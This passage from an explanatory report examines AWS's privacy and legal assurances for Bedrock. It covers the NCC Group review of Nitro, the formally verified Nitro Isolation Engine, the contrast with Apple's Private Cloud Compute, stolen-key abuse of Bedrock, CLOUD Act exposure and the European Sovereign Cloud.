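In late 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, to review Nitro. NCC Group published its report on 3 May 2023, more than a year before Betz's keynote. In the French edition, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven claims. The most important were that no AWS employee can log in to a server's underlying system and that no administrative interface can access customer content. Others covered encrypted storage, encrypted network traffic, the logging of administrative access and the controls on new software.

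Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supported all seven claims. They found no way for an employee to log in or get equivalent access, and no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Their finding on EBS volumes, a type of storage, applies only to encrypted volumes, and customers could still choose unencrypted ones.

Redford and Kuan reviewed Nitro's design by interviewing its engineers, including the lead engineer, and reading internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no practical testing and did not examine the implementation of particular components in depth. Their review did not cover the Nitro Cards, the hypervisor, its firmware or the physical security of the data centres. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data centre floor.

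NCC Group acknowledges in the report that, because of this method, it could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS's staff said or confirm that the working system matched the design. It also gave no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced. The exclusion of forced changes matters to customers who worry about governments, because a review of Nitro's design in 2023 cannot show what a court might later order AWS to change.

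AWS has sometimes described the result too broadly. Liguori wrote that the report "validates" the seven statements about Nitro's production hosts, the servers customers use, but Redford and Kuan limited their conclusions to the design. In early 2025, Betz told CRN that Nitro was "designed and validated in such a way that operators do not have access". The report is good evidence for the design, which AWS could easily have got wrong, but it does not show that AWS implemented it correctly.

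### A mathematical proof for part of Nitro

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about how it implemented one component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This is the part of the hypervisor that controls access to each virtual server's memory, processor state and devices. Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS made it generally available in June 2026.

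AWS's engineers proved that the engine prevents any unauthorised party from reading or changing a virtual server's private data. They also proved that the engine's code follows its specification, doesn't crash and avoids common memory errors. Unlike testing, which can try only some of the situations a program might meet, the proof covers every situation within its scope. A computer has checked the proof's 330,000 lines, according to Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*.

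The proof does not cover all of Nitro. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual server, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a working program, are correct. The engine is available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor, but not on older servers. The proof also concerns the boundary around a virtual server, so it cannot show what the Bedrock team's own software does with a prompt inside that boundary.

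AWS wrote both the engine and the proof. Saidi said the company planned to let third parties inspect them, which would allow outsiders to judge whether the specification and the assumptions are reasonable. In a 2026 conference talk, Wilson, another AWS engineer, listed four items under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims". Two were AWS's own technical papers, one was its service terms, and the fourth was the NCC Group review, the only item from outside the company.

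## How outside observers judged the assurances

Few outsiders responded publicly to what Betz said about data and AI. The clearest reactions came from Larry Carvalho, an independent analyst at Robust Cloud, and Ryan Lockard of the consulting firm Deloitte, both of whom TechTarget quoted after the June 2024 keynote. Most other coverage summarised the speech. Sharper criticism came later and was about AWS's decisions or cloud AI in general.

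### The comparison with Apple

Carvalho did not dispute anything Betz had said, and he thought AWS was right to concentrate on protecting AI data. He said its announcements conveyed that Nitro and other tools keep that data private, but that the company "could have done even more". He compared it with Apple, which had announced what it called a new privacy standard at its developer conference that week.

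Lockard said nearly all the organisations he worked with were at least exploring generative AI. "Everyone wants to know who has the data and where it's going," he said, and he thought answering those questions would be good business for AWS. His remark supports Betz's account of what customers feared, but Lockard did not say whether AWS's answers were good.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's paper on the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes a weakness of cloud AI services generally: outside researchers usually have no way to check a service's promise not to log certain data. A software update could start logging that data by accident, and nobody outside the company would notice.

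Apple promised to publish the software that runs on these servers, and to record a measurement of each version in a public log whose entries it cannot secretly remove. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server can prove it is running a version in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. iPhones would not send requests to a version that saved prompts unless Apple listed it in the log, and researchers could then inspect that version and find the change.

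AWS already had the underlying technology, attestation, and Apple's engineers named Nitro as one of the few existing examples. But AWS offered it so that customers could check their own software on rented servers, while Apple used it to let outsiders check Apple. That difference made Carvalho's comparison pointed.

Willison (2024) called the details of Apple's design "pretty extraordinary" and was most impressed by the attempt to make the guarantees enforceable and open to inspection. This was still partly planned in June 2024. Apple released the inspection tools and a virtual research lab that October, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

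The comparison was a little unfair to AWS at the time, because Apple controlled the phone, the server and the model, whereas Bedrock runs many companies' models for customers who write their own applications. That defence weakened in June 2026, when Apple began extending the system to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, and promised the same public inspection. Apple cautioned in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) described their side of the work in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, four days before Google introduced Betz as its cloud CISO. He is not known to have been involved in the work.

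Press assessments were milder and less specific. In March 2024, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that AWS was "taking a cautious approach" while Microsoft and Google had rushed to scale up generative AI products. That judgement concerned product launches and marketing, and the article did not test AWS's data protections. TechTarget's *Key cybersecurity takeaways from AWS re:Invent* noted growing concern over data privacy and accuracy in AI as a whole.

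### Stolen keys and careless settings

A customer could still lose its data even if AWS kept every promise. TechTarget's report on the keynote cited an IBM survey in which 82% of senior executives said trustworthy and secure AI was important, but only 24% were actively accounting for it in their generative AI projects.

In October 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) reported on an investigation by the security firm Permiso into the misuse of several organisations' AWS accounts. Intruders had used stolen credentials to run models on Bedrock. None of the organisations had turned on full logging of prompts and responses, so they could not see what the intruders had been doing.

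Permiso then published one of its own test keys with logging turned on. Within minutes, somebody was using it to run a sexual role-playing chat service. Over two days the service made more than 75,000 successful requests to the models, and the experiment cost Permiso $3,500. AWS sent several warnings about the exposed key, but its automatic restrictions did not at first block Bedrock. AWS later added Bedrock to the services it blocks when it finds an exposed key.

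AWS replied that its services were working as designed, that no customers had been put at risk, and that the researchers had deliberately ignored basic security practice. This was true of the experiment, but Permiso's research had started with real customers' accounts.

Sysdig, another security company, described a more serious case in February 2026. An intruder found working credentials in storage that the victim had left public, then gained wider permissions, moved through 19 of the identities AWS uses to control access, ran models on Bedrock and started GPU servers. AWS also treats this kind of attack as a realistic threat. Its security blog describes an incident investigation guide that works through a case in which a flaw in a web application leads to stolen credentials and then to unauthorised use of Bedrock.

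The intruders in Permiso's cases mainly wanted free use of expensive models, and the reporting does not show that they read the victims' business data. How much a stolen key exposes depends on its permissions. If a thief stole a key from the German bank's complaints tool that could only send prompts, the bank would face a large bill. If the key could also open the storage holding 20,000 past disputes, the thief could copy them even though they were encrypted at rest.

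Betz's advice holds up well here. He told customers to secure the whole application around a model and to watch what enters the prompt, and he never suggested that AWS could protect customers who lost their own keys. Full logging would have helped Permiso's clients, and some of the intruders avoided accounts that had it. But it also creates another copy of every sensitive prompt. A company that doesn't want that copy can still notice unusual activity with billing alarms and CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to its services.

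Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, criticised AWS's choice of defaults and warnings in June 2026, when Bedrock began requiring data sharing for Claude Fable 5. He accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings. But he complained that "AWS shipped this with no warning", and that anyone with the right kind of key could switch on sharing for a whole account before its security team had heard of the feature, as Securosis reported. A bank could follow Betz's advice carefully and still miss a new setting that allows its data to be shared.

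### What a court can demand

Data isolated from AWS's engineers is still subject to the law. As Microsoft explains in its report on government requests, the 2018 US CLOUD Act lets American law enforcement require a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The Act covers any provider with sufficient ties to the US, including European companies that operate there.

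According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, investigators need a warrant to obtain content, and a judge must find probable cause that the particular account contains evidence of a crime. Prosecutors who know that evidence is abroad must first get approval from a Justice Department office. Department guidance also advises them to ask a business for its own data before asking its cloud provider. AWS promises to redirect requests to the customer where it can, and to challenge orders that are too broad or conflict with EU law. These rules concern criminal investigations, and US intelligence agencies have separate powers.

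AWS reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the US. This is a good record, but AWS compiled it, and it excludes data stored inside the US. US authorities do issue warrants for data held abroad. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 US demands for consumer data, including 115 warrants for content stored outside the US.

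For a European company, the harder problem is a conflict of laws. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Fortuna (2026) writes in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* that a provider may therefore have to break one law to obey the other.

Encryption helps protect stored files from government demands if AWS cannot obtain the keys. AWS says it can comply with a demand only where it is technically able to, and that the CLOUD Act gives the authorities no new power to make it decrypt data. If a customer holds the only key, AWS can hand over only encrypted data, though the authorities can still seek the files from the customer.

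Such keys protect prompts much less, because Bedrock has to read them. Whether AWS could hand over a prompt later depends mostly on whether it kept a copy. If the German bank used Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would have no copy of its complaint. If the bank used Fable 5.2, AWS could probably produce the text for a court until the copy was deleted. The 2026 retention rules therefore affect legal access as well as privacy from AWS.

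In the critique that Securosis (2026) published on 10 June, Farris raised the related question of whether customers could trust Anthropic to refuse the US government while under pressure from the Department of Defense. AWS has since taken over the safety review, so customers have one less company to worry about, but AWS is just as subject to the Act.

### A European cloud that Amazon owns

AWS's strongest answer to European customers is its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with data centres in Brandenburg, Germany. It is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS, and customers need a new account to use it. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cloud is run by German companies created to operate it, only staff who live and work in the EU can access customer content, and AWS is gradually moving to staffing it with EU citizens. A contract addendum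 adds commitments on where data stays and how AWS handles official demands.

Moving to AWS's sovereign cloud is a bigger change than choosing an ordinary European Region. Amit Eyal Govrin, an analyst at theCUBE Research, pointed out that if AWS's Frankfurt Region fails, the engineer who gets the alert may be in Seattle or Hyderabad. SCHUFA, a German credit agency with data on more than 69 million consumers, plans to move systems to the sovereign cloud. In an article that Amazon published, SCHUFA's technology chief praised the lack of access from outside Europe.

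Bedrock is available in AWS's sovereign cloud with a growing selection of models. In May 2026, AWS announced that its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI would follow in the coming months, according to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. By late September, Bedrock there offered Google's Gemma 4, the sovereign cloud's first open-weight family. Requests to Gemma 4 stay in Brandenburg, and AWS keeps no prompts or responses by default, although it may make exceptions for some models to detect abuse, according to 최 (2026) in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*.

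None of this removes Amazon's ownership. InfoQ (2026) contrasted the arrangement with AWS's regions in China, which independent Chinese companies operate. It also quoted Eric Swanson of the car retailer CarMax, who said that US law "can still apply to the provider" wherever the equipment runs. Govrin's team reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 after grading seven large cloud companies. Anthony (2026) wrote in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* that none of them had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

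AWS can fairly reply that a US order would have to pass through European managers and staff who are bound by EU law and can hand over only the data its systems let them read. That makes disclosure harder, but a US court might still regard the data as under Amazon's control. In *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the law firm CMS suggests that a sovereign or national cloud may suit organisations that must keep data in a particular place or that handle very sensitive material.

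On 2 December 2026, AWS announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). A customer worried about US orders would still need to know whether AWS could reach the data there, because the legal test depends more on control than on where the data is stored.

### Checking that nobody trained on the data

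A customer can see its own prompts and the model's responses, but not what AWS does with the text in between. Auditors, however, can examine internal records and find out whether staff followed the company's rules on who may copy or read data. AWS supports more than 140 security standards and certifications, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an AWS-sponsored article.

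AWS itself wrote the framework of commitments and controls for its sovereign cloud, and has asked an independent auditor to check that it complies. Such an audit is useful evidence about access and location, but a certificate for access controls does not show that no text ever entered a training set unless the auditor also examined where the training data came from.

A contract gives AWS a reason to keep its promises and gives a customer grounds to sue if it does not. But the customer would have to discover the breach and then prove its losses. The customer almost certainly would not discover secret training on its data through routine use of Bedrock, though a former employee or internal documents from a lawsuit might reveal it.

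Farris came closest to a public accusation. He argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers, and that AWS had given this up. InfoQ (2026) set his critique beside a Reddit commenter's objection that Anthropic was keeping the text for safety evaluation. The commenter considered this a different threat from prompts becoming part of a future Claude, but still a legitimate concern for healthcare and finance. The distinction is sound, because permission to share text for safety checks is not evidence that anyone trained a model on it.

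The reporting on these disputes contains no documented case of AWS or a model provider training a base model on Bedrock customers' data. This is only weak evidence that the promise has been kept, because reporters were covering stolen keys and data sharing, not looking for such a case. A customer's own tests would add little. The German bank could put an invented name in its prompts and check whether a later base model repeats it. The bank would have good reason to investigate if the name appeared, but would learn very little if it didn't, because models do not repeat most of the text they learn from.
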